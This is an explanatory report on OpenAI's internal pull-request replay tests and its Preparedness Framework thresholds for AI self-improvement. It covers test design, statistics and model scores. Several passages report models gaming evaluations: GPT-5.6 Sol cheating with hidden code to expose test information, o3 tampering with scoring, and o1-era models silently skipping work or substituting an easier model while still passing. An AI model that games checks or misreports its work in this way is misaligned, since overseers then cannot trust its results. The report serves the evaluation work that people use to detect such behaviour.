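# How Much Research Engineering AI Models Can Do at Frontier Labs: Pull-Request Tests and What They Show

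## Pull requests, research engineers, and why labs test for both

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, run on software that their own staff write. Much of it never reaches a customer. It prepares training data, runs experiments across thousands of chips and scores the models that come out. In January 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began to publish results from a test of how much of this work its models could do. The test takes a code change that an OpenAI employee once made, gives a model the code as it stood before the change, and checks whether the model can produce a working equivalent. The model o3 scored 44%, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). (A system card is the report on abilities, risks and safeguards that a lab publishes with a model.)

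That 44% is a score on a test, and a model could earn it without having contributed anything to OpenAI's working code. Readers often mistake it for the share of OpenAI's code that AI writes. The way code gets into a lab's systems helps explain the confusion.

### How a change enters the codebase

A research engineer builds and maintains the software and systems used in AI research. For example, if a research scientist suspects that a model would learn better with its training data in a different order, the research engineer writes the code that reorders the data, gets the experiment to run on several hundred chips without crashing, and works out why the results differ from one day to the next. The two jobs overlap, and many people at the labs do some of each. Engineering work leaves an unusually good record because most of it enters a shared codebase through pull requests, which are proposed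 sets of changes that colleagues review before anyone accepts them.

Suppose a lab's training runs sometimes crash and restart from the last saved copy of the model. Ines, an engineer, notices that after each restart the program returns to the start of the dataset, so the model trains on the same documents twice. She opens a branch, a parallel version of the codebase where she can work without affecting anyone else's code, and changes forty lines so that the program saves its place in the data along with the model. She also writes a unit test, a short program that automatically checks one piece of behavior. The test stops a small training run after 100 steps, restarts it, and confirms that the next batch of data is number 101. Then she opens a pull request with a paragraph explaining the problem and her fix.

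The lab's servers run all the existing tests on her branch. One fails because copies saved last month contain no record of their place in the data, so Ines adds a fallback for them. A colleague reads the changed lines and asks what happens when sixty-four machines read different parts of the dataset at once, which Ines had not considered. She revises the code, the tests pass, the colleague approves, and she merges the pull request. This adds her change, which has grown from forty lines to sixty, to the main codebase, and everyone's next training run uses it.

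A pull-request replay test reuses most of this. The testers restore the codebase to its state before the merge, describe the change they want, let the model work, and run tests that the model cannot see. The test leaves out some of what Ines did. The model doesn't have to notice the repeated documents, because the description already contains the diagnosis. There is also no colleague to bring up the sixty-four machines, so that issue is checked only if someone thought to write a test for it.

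### Four quantities behind "AI does the coding"

The pass rate on replayed pull requests is the share of attempts in which a model reproduces a past human change well enough to pass the tests. If a model passes Ines's task in four of ten attempts, it scores 40% on that task. OpenAI's 44% is this kind of pass rate. The model worked in a test environment on problems that employees had already solved, so the figure doesn't measure how much code models were contributing to OpenAI at the time.

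Authorship share is the fraction of new or merged code that a model wrote. It depends heavily on whether labs count characters, lines, commits (the saved steps that make up a pull request) or whole pull requests. Suppose Ines tells a model what is wrong and it writes fifty of the sixty lines in her pull request. The model's share is 83% by lines, although Ines made the diagnosis. Its share by pull requests could be 100% or zero, depending on whether the lab credits the tool or the person who submitted the work. Authorship share can also differ from the pass rate. A very good model has an authorship share of zero if nobody uses it, while engineers can end up with a mostly machine-written codebase by giving a mediocre model the easy jobs, retrying when it fails and correcting its mistakes.

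Merged pull requests per engineer is a count of output. If Ines merges five a week one year and eight a week the next, she may be getting more done, or she may be splitting her work into smaller pieces, which are easier to review.

The speed of research is how quickly the lab arrives at better models, and it is the hardest of these to observe. Ines's repair may save two days in a training run that lasts two months, but experiments still wait for chips, and somebody still has to decide which ones get them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but cautioned that overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics" because research has many potential bottlenecks. It added that the figures fitted a broad impression among staff that coding agents were meaningfully speeding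 up research. Both statements can be true, but it is hard to measure how far progress lags behind the metrics.

### Why a lab tests for its own engineers' jobs

Many companies want to know whether AI can do their programming. AI labs have a further reason to find out, because their programming produces AI. If a model can do a useful part of the research that leads to its successor, the successor may arrive sooner and do a larger part of the research on the model after that. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called the extreme version an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle in which a system's improvements to itself make it better at improving itself, and its abilities grow faster than people can anticipate or react to.

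Whether the loop would accelerate out of control is disputed and depends on the bottlenecks just mentioned. But a lab that wants early warning has to measure something well before that point, and engineering work is a natural choice because it is plentiful and comes with tests. OpenAI explained the purpose of its pull-request test by saying that a key goal of its work on self-improvement is to measure "if and when models can automate the job of an OpenAI research engineer".

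OpenAI is also trying to build this capability. In a September 2026 post, it said that by its own measurements it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It argues, among other things, that such a system could also work on safety. A rising score on a test of research engineering is therefore a warning sign under OpenAI's safety policy but progress for its research organization. That gives outsiders some reason to care about who runs these tests and who interprets the results.

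### OpenAI's thresholds for AI research ability

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. It lists the abilities the company tracks, the levels at which each becomes worrying, and what OpenAI must do when a model reaches them. The December 2023 beta grouped AI research with a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and survive without human help, under the broad heading "model autonomy". The heading had four levels, from Low to Critical.

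A model could reach Medium by carrying out well-specified coding tasks on a standalone or toy codebase. High required it to "execute open-ended, novel ML [machine learning] tasks on a production ML codebase" that would be a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example was a pull request that trains a new model on highly diverse data to make it better at editing codebases, using the company's internal tools and documentation. A model could reach Critical by doing AI research fully autonomously, for instance by finding and validating a way to get the same results with half the computing power. Under the beta's rules, OpenAI would release only models rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those rated High or below.

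Pull requests thus appeared in OpenAI's safety policy about thirteen months before the company published a score on them. But the one in the policy's example amounts to a small research project, much bigger than Ines's sixty lines. Under this wording, a model that handled ordinary pull requests well would not have reached High.

OpenAI replaced the beta in April 2025. The new version dropped the Low and Medium levels and was the first revision since the framework's debut, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It also split up "model autonomy". Self-replication and the ability to act for long periods without direction became research categories, which OpenAI studies but does not yet treat as fully developed threats. "AI self-improvement" became a separate tracked category, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness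 Framework* (2025) justifies the split on the grounds that self-improvement poses a separate danger, a fast and hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities, and needs different tests.

A model now reaches High when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Fixing the date keeps the threshold from rising as researchers adopt AI tools. A researcher in 2026 who already spends the day directing coding agents would be a poor baseline for judging what the agents add.

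Critical means that a model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with "fully automated AI R&D". Either of two indicators is enough. OpenAI's leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator, visible only after progress has sped up, is a generational improvement in models (such as from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a generation in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

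At the High level for self-improvement, OpenAI needs stronger security controls, but it presents the level mainly as a milestone by which it should have made real progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical would require. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, because new capabilities and risks might by then be appearing too quickly for it to oversee them or keep the system under human control.

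Between 2023 and 2025, the High threshold changed from a kind of task that a model can perform to an effect that a model has on a workforce. A replay test gives fairly direct evidence about the task but only indirect evidence about the effect. The framework gives no way to convert a pass rate into "a mid-career research engineer for everyone", so OpenAI has to judge from several proxies. The judgment was easy for o3, which OpenAI placed below High. The model did well on narrow coding problems, but OpenAI considered these "much simpler than the work of a competent autonomous research assistant" and found that the model performed poorly on more realistic or open-ended tests.

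The Critical threshold has drawn sharper criticism. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online essay, calls it too permissive and impossible to measure, since OpenAI has defined neither a "generational improvement" nor "several months". The essay also objects that OpenAI certifies itself. In the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators. The essay proposes stopping development once an independent body finds that a model has a "time horizon" of two months, meaning that it completes tasks of that length half the time. This measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half.

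The complaint about measurement is hard to answer, because one example of a generation isn't enough to show how to recognize the next. The remedy is also flawed, because a time horizon is again a measure of what a model can do on test tasks. A lab could cross the two-month line without its research speeding up much, or see a dangerous acceleration before reaching it.

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the High level for self-improvement. Nineteen months earlier, o3 had fallen well short. Astra's companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach that level either. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credited the company for openly admitting that Astra had reached High, but he did not expect its added monitoring and alignment checks to be enough if they were ever badly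 needed. The 2025 thresholds may soon change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of OpenAI's main competitors, have set comparable thresholds in different units. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had one threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and another for AI that could bring about two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 also gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of a worrying acceleration, and set a separate level for models that could replace any team of Google researchers working on AI algorithms at similar cost. The essay on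 OpenAI's red line uses the Anthropic figure as evidence that a fivefold speed-up is too high a bar. The comparison is fair but limited, because the labs attached different obligations to their thresholds, so a lower number need not mean a stricter policy.

### What labs could measure in 2023 and 2024

When OpenAI wrote its beta framework, the best public test of practical programming was SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues had released two months earlier, in October 2023. It already applied the replay idea to public code. Its 2,294 problems come from twelve open-source Python projects, and each is based on a merged pull request that fixed a reported issue and included tests. A model receives the codebase and the text of the issue and must write a patch, a set of edits that fixes the problem. It succeeds if the patched code passes the tests. The best model in the original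 paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved just under 2% of the issues.

Some of those failures occurred because the benchmark's issue descriptions were too vague to act on or its tests rejected correct solutions. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human reviewers had checked for such defects, though some remained. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved about a third of the subset.

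OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (December 2024) reported a top score of 41.3%, for o1-preview, and 40.9% for o1. Because o1 could not run code or edit files through tools, OpenAI tested the models with Agentless, an open-source scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and handles its output). OpenAI allowed five tries at a patch and averaged the success rate over the tries that produced one. Four months later, it tested o3 on 477 of the 500 problems, using its own scaffold designed for repeated editing and debugging. A version of o3 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests scored 71%. Some of that gain must come from the scaffold. Even so, 71% is far above the 44% that o3 scored on OpenAI's own pull requests, which suggests that success on well-described issues in public Python projects carries over only in part to a lab's internal code.

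The o1 card had no pull-request test. To judge whether o1 could contribute to AI research, OpenAI had the SWE-bench Verified result and three other kinds of evidence, including its interview for research engineers and MLE-bench. The interview was given as 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems. Models did very well on these, but OpenAI pointed out that an interview question takes about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year. MLE-bench is a set of 75 past data-science competitions in which a model has to build and train other models. With ten attempts at each competition, o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 37% of the competitions.

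The remaining tests asked models to complete practical jobs on a computer, such as setting up a server to run Mistral 7B, a small language model. The automatic grader passed some attempts, but when OpenAI's staff read them, they found that the models had silently skipped major parts of the work. In several, the model had substituted an easier model for the one requested. OpenAI counted these attempts as failures and rated o1 Low for model autonomy. Its tests covered hour-long puzzles, competitions and other people's open-source software, but not yet the code that its own research engineers wrote.

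## How OpenAI replays its own past pull requests

OpenAI calls its test on that code "OpenAI PRs" (PR stands for pull request). Most of what outsiders know about the test comes from one paragraph that OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model released in January 2025. The company has repeated that paragraph in later cards with few changes.

Each task replays a pull request that an OpenAI employee made to the company's internal code. The model gets the old codebase and a prompt describing what needs to change, then reads and edits files over many steps using command-line tools and Python. When it finishes, the testers run hidden unit tests, and the rollout (one complete attempt) succeeds only if every test passes. People write the prompts, the unit tests and some hints.

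### An invented task, attempted four times

Suppose the testers picked Ines's pull request, which stops a training run from repeating documents after a crash. In the prompt, they explain that the program returns to the start of the dataset after a restart, and they ask for a fix that saves its place in the data along with the model. Older saved copies must still load. They then write three hidden tests. The first stops a small run after 100 steps and checks that it resumes with batch 101. The second loads a copy saved before the change. The third restarts a run on four simulated machines and checks that each continues from its own place in the data.

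On its first attempt, the model finds the code that saves the training state and the code in a different folder that handles the data, then edits both. When it tries a restart with a short script, all four machines resume from the same place, so it gives each machine its own record. It adds a fallback for older copies, and all three tests pass.

The second attempt is similar, except that the model doesn't account for runs on several machines. Two tests pass and one fails, so the attempt scores zero, the same as if the model had deleted the data code.

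On the third attempt, the model writes a fix that would work in practice. But the attempt fails because the hidden test reads the saved position from `data_position`, and the model has named it `loader_offset`. A hint giving the name would have prevented this, which may be one reason the tasks have hints.

The fourth attempt passes with a poor fix. After a restart, the program reads through the data from the beginning until it reaches the right place. That takes a moment on the test's tiny dataset and could take hours on a real one. The model scores 50% on the task because its first and fourth attempts pass, though an engineer would have kept the first and third.

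### How the design affects the score

The main advantage of testing on private code is that models can't have found the answers on the web. SWE-bench uses public projects, so the human fix for every problem is online and can end up in a model's training data, which testers call contamination. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), on an agent that carries out multi-step research on the web, classes SWE-bench Verified as contaminated and the internal pull requests as uncontaminated, because the company's codebase is not accessible from the internet. This reasoning would not cover a model that OpenAI had trained on its own internal code, which it might well do to give its staff better coding tools.

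Because the tasks are private, outsiders also can't inspect them, repeat the test or try it on a model from Anthropic or Google. Any mistakes remain until OpenAI notices them. Starting with o3-mini, OpenAI fixed an infrastructure fault that had caused incorrect grading on a minority of the tasks. It estimated that the fix might add one to five percentage points to earlier models' scores, but it kept publishing the old scores for reference. Five points would be a large correction for o1, which passed only about one task in eight.

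OpenAI-Proof Q&A, another private test, had worse flaws. It asks models to diagnose 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. OpenAI had used the test in at least four system cards by July 2026, when the company retired it in the GPT-5.6 card after finding on review that models could not solve some of the problems under the test conditions. Public benchmarks have flawed tasks too, as OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* notes of the original SWE-bench, but anyone can look for them.

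OpenAI turns off web browsing for the pull-request test because a model with web access might leak internal code. On several other tests, OpenAI is concerned that a browsing model would look up the answers. Without browsing, the model can't read the online documentation for an unfamiliar software library, as an engineer could, and has to rely on its training and the codebase. This probably hurts its performance, but perhaps not by much, since the deep research agent scored 68% on SWE-bench Verified both with and without browsing.

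The prompts, however, make the tasks easier because they already define the problem. Hints may give away more, but OpenAI doesn't explain what they contain or how many tasks have them. In a cybersecurity test in the o3 card, the hints were a rough plan for breaking into a simulated network, and OpenAI reported results with and without them. With hints, o3 and o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside it, got significantly further into the network, though neither completed the task. OpenAI reports no such comparison for pull requests, so it's unclear how much hints contributed to o3's 44%.

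All-or-nothing grading is strict, and it can make a small gain in reliability look like a large gain in ability. Suppose a task has five requirements and a model meets each of them 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all five in about 44% of its attempts (0.85⁵). If its reliability on each requirement rises to 95%, its score rises to 77%. Many of the failures behind the 44% score can therefore be near misses. PaperBench, a test in which models try to reproduce published AI research, avoids this problem by dividing 20 papers into 8,316 separately graded pieces.

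The need for a unit test also limits what kind of work can appear. A unit test runs code on a known input and checks the result, which suits Ines's fix well. It is much less suited to work such as making a training run 10% faster on thousands of chips, tidying a confusing design, or finding out why two experiments gave conflicting results. OpenAI acknowledged in the o3-mini card that only some kinds of task lend themselves to measurable grading. Yet the card's overview table listed the pull requests as "Real world ML research tasks", which is too broad a label for code changes that a unit test can check.

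It is also unclear how well the tests detect damage to the rest of the codebase. SWE-bench uses some tests that should fail before the fix and pass after it, and others, called regression tests, that should pass both before and after. The regression tests check that the fix hasn't broken unrelated features. For its own pull requests, OpenAI mentions only "task-specific tests". These may include regression tests, but if they don't, a model can break something elsewhere and still pass.

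### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI describes the test or its successor in several system cards, including those for o3-mini, deep research, o3 and o4-mini, GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5. All seven descriptions omit the number of tasks, how OpenAI chose them, how many attempts each model made per task, how long the original work took, and how well a human engineer would do under the same conditions.

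OpenAI has given more detail about some of its other tests. The card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, gives the number of competitions and papers in the headings for MLE-bench and PaperBench ("n=30" and "n=10") but gives no number for the pull requests. The GPT-5.5 card describes a debugging test with 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to solve. It also gives rough estimates of the time for each bug and shows that the model became less reliable on the longer ones. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same analysis for the pull requests, though a 44% pass rate on half-hour fixes would show much less ability than 44% on changes that took a week.

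A pull request can become a task only if the codebase still runs in its old state, somebody can describe the change in a prompt, and a unit test can check the result. Small, self-contained changes are more likely to meet these conditions than sprawling ones. OpenAI's tasks may therefore be easier than its average pull request, but it has published nothing that would show whether they are.

A human baseline would help because 100% may not be the right standard. The original engineer's change presumably passes the tests because they were built around it, but a colleague working from the prompt alone could miss a hidden requirement like `data_position`. OpenAI did recruit 19 scientists with PhDs for a biology test on finding errors in laboratory protocols, and their median score was 42%. Without a similar baseline for pull requests, it is unclear whether o3's 44% is far below a competent engineer's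 score or close to it.

It is also hard to tell whether the tasks changed over time. An unchanged description is weak evidence that the test stayed the same, because OpenAI reuses text from card to card, sometimes carelessly. The GPT-5.2-Codex card names "ChatGPT agent", a different OpenAI product, as the one editing the files, and the self-improvement section of the GPT-5.5 card begins with a conclusion about GPT-5.4 Thinking.

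### How precise is a score of 44%?

OpenAI's usual measure for tests like this is pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. If a model passes one task on all four attempts, another on two of four and a third on none, its pass@1 is 50%. OpenAI scored some cybersecurity challenges by pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt would have a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@12 of about 72%.

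OpenAI calculates 95% confidence intervals for pass@1 using a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. If a model has made four attempts at each task, the bootstrap randomly draws four results from those four for every task, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the overall score. This is repeated thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. The set of tasks stays the same throughout.

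The interval describes how much the score might change if OpenAI ran the same tasks again, but not how much it might change with a different set of pull requests. OpenAI warned in the o3-mini card that the method can understate uncertainty when a dataset is very small, and can give overly narrow intervals when a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails a task.

To see how much this could matter, assume that the test has 100 tasks, and that a model always passes 44 of them and always fails the other 56. Resampling the attempts gives 44% every time, so the interval has no width at all. Now treat the 100 tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar pull requests. The standard error, a measure of how far the score typically strays because of the luck of the draw, is

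√(0.44 × 0.56 / 100) ≈ 0.05

or five percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that distance each way, from roughly 34% to 54%. With 50 tasks the margin would be about 14 points, and with 400 it would be about 5. These are the largest margins that the choice of tasks can produce. If the model passes many tasks only some of the time, the choice matters less and the luck of each attempt matters more.

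In April 2025, o3 scored 44% and o4-mini 39%. If each model had faced its own random set of 100 tasks, the margin of error on the five-point gap would be about 14 points, far too wide to say which model was better. But they presumably faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more informative. If o3 passed everything o4-mini passed plus five more tasks, that would be fair evidence that o3 was better, because two equally good models would split five disagreements that unevenly only one time in sixteen. If o3 instead passed 25 tasks that o4-mini failed, and o4-mini passed 20 that o3 failed, the gap would still be five points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Distinguishing these cases requires task-by-task results, which OpenAI did not publish in the o3 card.

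This arithmetic doesn't correct for how OpenAI chose the tasks. If the company favored pull requests that were easy to test, adding thousands more of the same kind would make the score more precise, but it would still measure performance on easily tested pull requests rather than on OpenAI's pull requests as a whole.

### Why scores might be too low or too high

OpenAI describes its scores as lower bounds on what a model can do. It argues in the o3 card that different prompting, further training, longer rollouts or another scaffold might bring out abilities that its tests missed.

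o3-mini scored 0% on the pull requests, and OpenAI suspected that much of the trouble was its use of tools. The model kept trying to call a command-line tool that did not exist, even after repeated feedback. On SWE-bench Verified, the released version of o3-mini scored 39% with the Agentless scaffold, while a slightly different version scored 61% with OpenAI's own editing and debugging tools. Taken as a measure of coding ability, the 0% would have been much too low.

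The argument implies that a model might pass more of these same tasks, not that o3 could do at least 44% of a research engineer's work. Clear prompts, hints, self-contained tasks and gaps in the hidden tests can all raise a score above what the model would achieve in an ordinary week at the company. For a safety team deciding whether a model could be dangerous, underestimating it is the worse mistake, so OpenAI has good reason to stress the lower bound. But someone who wants to know how much engineering AI can take over has to worry about overestimates too.

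A model can also pass without solving the problem. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks than by any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. The cheating included intermediate submissions with hidden code meant to expose information about the tests. Reading the successful attempts would catch some of this, as it did when OpenAI checked its practical computer tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say in any of the seven cards that it did this for the pull-request tests.

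### Monorepo-Bench

In February 2026 OpenAI replaced the test with Monorepo-Bench. A monorepo is a single large repository holding the code for many projects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same procedure for it as before, and people still write the prompts, tests and hints.

OpenAI said the old test used "pull request contributions by OpenAI employees", taken directly from internal pull requests, but it describes the Monorepo-Bench tasks as "pull-request style contributions" in a large internal repository. The new wording may mean the same thing, or it may mean that some tasks are no longer real changes by employees. OpenAI also dropped the sentence about measuring when models could automate a research engineer's job, and it changed the label from machine-learning research to software engineering and research engineering, which fits the tasks better.

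OpenAI did not explain the switch when it introduced Monorepo-Bench, in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) a month later, or in the GPT-5.5 card that April. Without knowing how the tasks differ, readers can't treat scores on the two tests as a single series. OpenAI did run GPT-5.2-Codex on both, which provides one point of comparison.

OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench after about five months. The GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 explains that the test was "becoming saturated", meaning that models were scoring too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. OpenAI wanted more realistic, end-to-end tasks, so its new set covers debugging research experiments, writing fast code for its own chips, training small models, improving existing ones and entering data-science competitions. OpenAI did not say what score it regarded as the maximum on Monorepo-Bench. If some of the tasks were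 impossible, as in OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a model could reach the highest achievable score while still failing a fair number of attempts.

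## The scores, from GPT-4o to o3 and after

OpenAI states exact pull-request test scores in its text for only a few models, including 0% for o3-mini, 44% for o3 and 39% for o4-mini. More often, it plots the score on a chart and adds a sentence ranking the model against others.

| Date | Model | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | OpenAI PRs | Above 0%; chart only |
| January 2025 | o1 | OpenAI PRs | About 12%; 30 points below deep research |
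| January 2025 | o3-mini | OpenAI PRs | 0% |
| February 2025 | Deep research | OpenAI PRs | About 42%; chart reading |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI PRs | About 7%; 35 points below deep research |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI PRs | 44% |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | OpenAI PRs | 39% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI PRs | Chart only |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (thinking version) | OpenAI PRs | Highest to date; chart only |
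| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI PRs | No confirmed figure |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | OpenAI PRs | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex; chart only |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI PRs | Same as GPT-5.2 Thinking; chart only |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Monorepo-Bench | Close to both GPT-5.2 models; chart only |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Monorepo-Bench | Slightly above comparison models; chart only |
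| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Monorepo-Bench | Slightly above comparison models; chart only |

The three figures marked "about" depend on one another. Readers of the chart usually put deep research at 42%. OpenAI wrote that deep research beat o1 by 30 points. In the card for GPT-4.5, a large model released the same month, OpenAI wrote that deep research beat GPT-4.5 by 35 points. If 42% is right, o1 scored about 12% and GPT-4.5 about 7%.

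The written statements alone lead to nearly the same answer. GPT-4.5 can't have scored below zero, so deep research scored at least 35%. In April OpenAI called o3's 44% the highest score on the test, so deep research scored at most 44%. That puts o1 between 5% and 14%.

The table also has more rows than separate steps of progress. OpenAI built deep research on an early version of o3, so the move from 42% to 44% is close to measuring the same model twice. ChatGPT agent also belongs to the o3 family, and GPT-5.2-Codex is a version of GPT-5.2 adapted for coding. The only large step on the original test is from o1 to o3. Models before o3 scored low, the o3 family scored around 40%, and GPT-5 scored higher.

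### What the jump to o3 consists of

O3-mini's score of zero in January, both with and without safety training, makes the rise look steeper than it was. The model probably scored zero largely because it called a tool that didn't exist, and OpenAI thought the long conversations that resulted had hurt its performance further.

It's hard to say what o3-mini would have scored without this problem, because its SWE-bench Verified results give two crude estimates that are far apart. With OpenAI's own tools it solved 61% of that benchmark, between o1's 48% and deep research's 68%. Interpolating between those two models' scores would put o3-mini at about 30% on the pull requests. But with the Agentless scaffold it solved only 39% of SWE-bench Verified, about the same as GPT-4.5, which would suggest a pull-request score near GPT-4.5's 7%.

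o1 is a better starting point, and the gap from there to o3 is about 32 points. The grading fault mentioned earlier explains a little of it. With the one to five points that the repair might add, o1 would have scored 13% to 17%, which leaves a gap of 27 to 31 points.

Cheating probably explains less. METR caught o3 trying to game the scoring in roughly 1% of attempts at METR's own tasks. The rate varied between tasks, and on one where the model had to make chip code faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. The model could reach the scoring code in that task, whereas OpenAI hides the tests for its pull requests.

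Most of the jump is still unexplained. SWE-bench Verified is a useful comparison because scores on it rose over the same months, though by less. One score starts at 12% and the other at 48%, so comparing successes per failure is less misleading than comparing percentage points. On the pull requests, o1 passed about one attempt for every seven it failed, and deep research passed about five for every seven it failed. That ratio improved fivefold, or about three and a half times if o1 is given the full five-point correction. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose from a little under one success per failure to a little over two.

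Even on SWE-bench, where the rise was smaller, much of it may come from the scaffold. OpenAI tested o1 with Agentless and deep research with its own tool-based scaffold. o3-mini scored 22 points higher with the tool-based scaffold than with Agentless, although OpenAI used slightly different versions of the model. That difference is larger than the gap between o1 and deep research. With the tool-based scaffold, o3 scored 71%, only ten points more than o3-mini's 61%.

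A model's score can also change for less obvious reasons. In December 2024 OpenAI reported a score of 40.9% for o1 on SWE-bench Verified, and a month later 48%, both times with Agentless. The January run left out 23 of the benchmark's 500 problems, but even if o1 had failed all 23 in December, dropping them would have raised its score only to 42.9%. OpenAI may have tested a newer version of o1 in January, as it often does for models already in use.

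The scaffolds may also explain why the two tests diverged. Agentless takes a model through fixed steps that each require only text, so a model can do well without using tools. That suited o1, which did not support running code or editing files. The pull requests require both. OpenAI doesn't explain how o1 worked on them, though for another set of practical tasks it wrote a simple program that extracted Python commands from o1's answers and ran them. o3 was designed to use tools as it reasons. If tool use held o1 back, o3 should have gained more on the pull requests than on SWE-bench, and it did.

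### Where deep research pulled ahead

OpenAI's results for GPT-4.5 and deep research show the same pattern. They include scores on SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance programming jobs. The model has to do the job itself in the coding tasks and pick the best of several proposed solutions in the management tasks.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-4.5 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
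| SWE-Lancer, management | Choose the best proposed solution | 44% | 51% |
| SWE-Lancer, coding | Complete a freelance programming job | 20% | About 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported issue in public code | 38% | 68% |
| Practical computer tasks | Complete steps of jobs such as setting up a server | 40% | 78% |
| OpenAI PRs | Reproduce a change to OpenAI's code | About 7% | About 42% |
| MLE-bench | Win a medal in a data-science competition | 11% | 11% |

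The two models were almost equally good at choosing a solution, but deep research was more than twice as good at carrying one out. The difference seems to have more to do with working through a job without getting lost or stuck than with recognizing good code.

Deep research also differs from GPT-4.5 in that it reasons at length before it answers. Comparing both with o1 helps separate the effect of reasoning from that of tools, since o1 also reasons but couldn't use tools in the same way. On SWE-Lancer's coding tasks, o1 did slightly worse than GPT-4.5 and about a third as well as deep research. On the pull requests, o1 beat GPT-4.5 by about 5 points, or by 6 to 10 after correcting o1's score for the grading problem. GPT-4.5's score needs no correction because OpenAI tested it after fixing the grading. o1's kind of reasoning therefore helped, but much less than whatever OpenAI added between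 o1 and deep research.

Coding puzzles give similar evidence. On the programming questions from OpenAI's interview for research engineers, o3-mini scored 92% and deep research 79%. On the pull requests, o3-mini scored 0% and deep research about 42%. A general improvement in writing short pieces of code can't explain that reversal. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests show the tool problem more directly. Some older models sometimes failed to properly read a partial solution OpenAI had given them, while o3 and o4-mini stayed on task and ran complicated commands correctly.

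Deep research's tie on MLE-bench is a reason for caution, because those competitions also involve many steps of running code. OpenAI used different scaffolds for the two models, which might have hidden a difference. Another possibility is that better tool use helps mainly when the task is already well defined.

Reliable tool use was probably a large part of the jump, but these results can't show how large. o3 may also have understood unfamiliar code better, planned better or noticed more of its own mistakes. OpenAI could separate these causes by sorting failed attempts by what went wrong, but it has published no such breakdown. The jump came mainly from better tool use if most of o1's failures were commands that never ran, and mainly from better programming if o1 usually produced a complete but incorrect change.

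Whether the gain came from better tool use or better engineering perhaps doesn't matter much to someone who wants the work done, since an engineer who can't operate the company's tools isn't much use either. It matters more for forecasting, because a model can gain only once from learning to call tools correctly. If the score had kept rising at the pace from o1 in December 2024 to o3 in April 2025, about eight points a month, it would have reached 100% by around November 2025. By August it was clear that this would not happen.

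### How OpenAI used the scores in its risk ratings

The pull-request scores had little visible effect on OpenAI's ratings. OpenAI had rated o1 Low for model autonomy, but o3-mini became the first model to reach Medium, in the same system card that reported its 0% on the pull-request test. OpenAI based the change on o3-mini's SWE-bench Verified results, which it took as evidence that the model could "competently execute well-specified coding tasks", matching the framework's description of Medium at the time.

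A month later, deep research had the highest pull-request score so far, and OpenAI again rated it Medium. OpenAI gave almost the same explanation as before, that the model did well on SWE-bench Verified but poorly on tests of real-world machine-learning research. Yet OpenAI also classed the pull requests as research tasks, and the score on them had risen from 0% in the earlier card to about 42%. OpenAI may have considered 42% poor or given more weight to the 11% on MLE-bench. GPT-4.5 reached Medium only for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its autonomy rating was Low.

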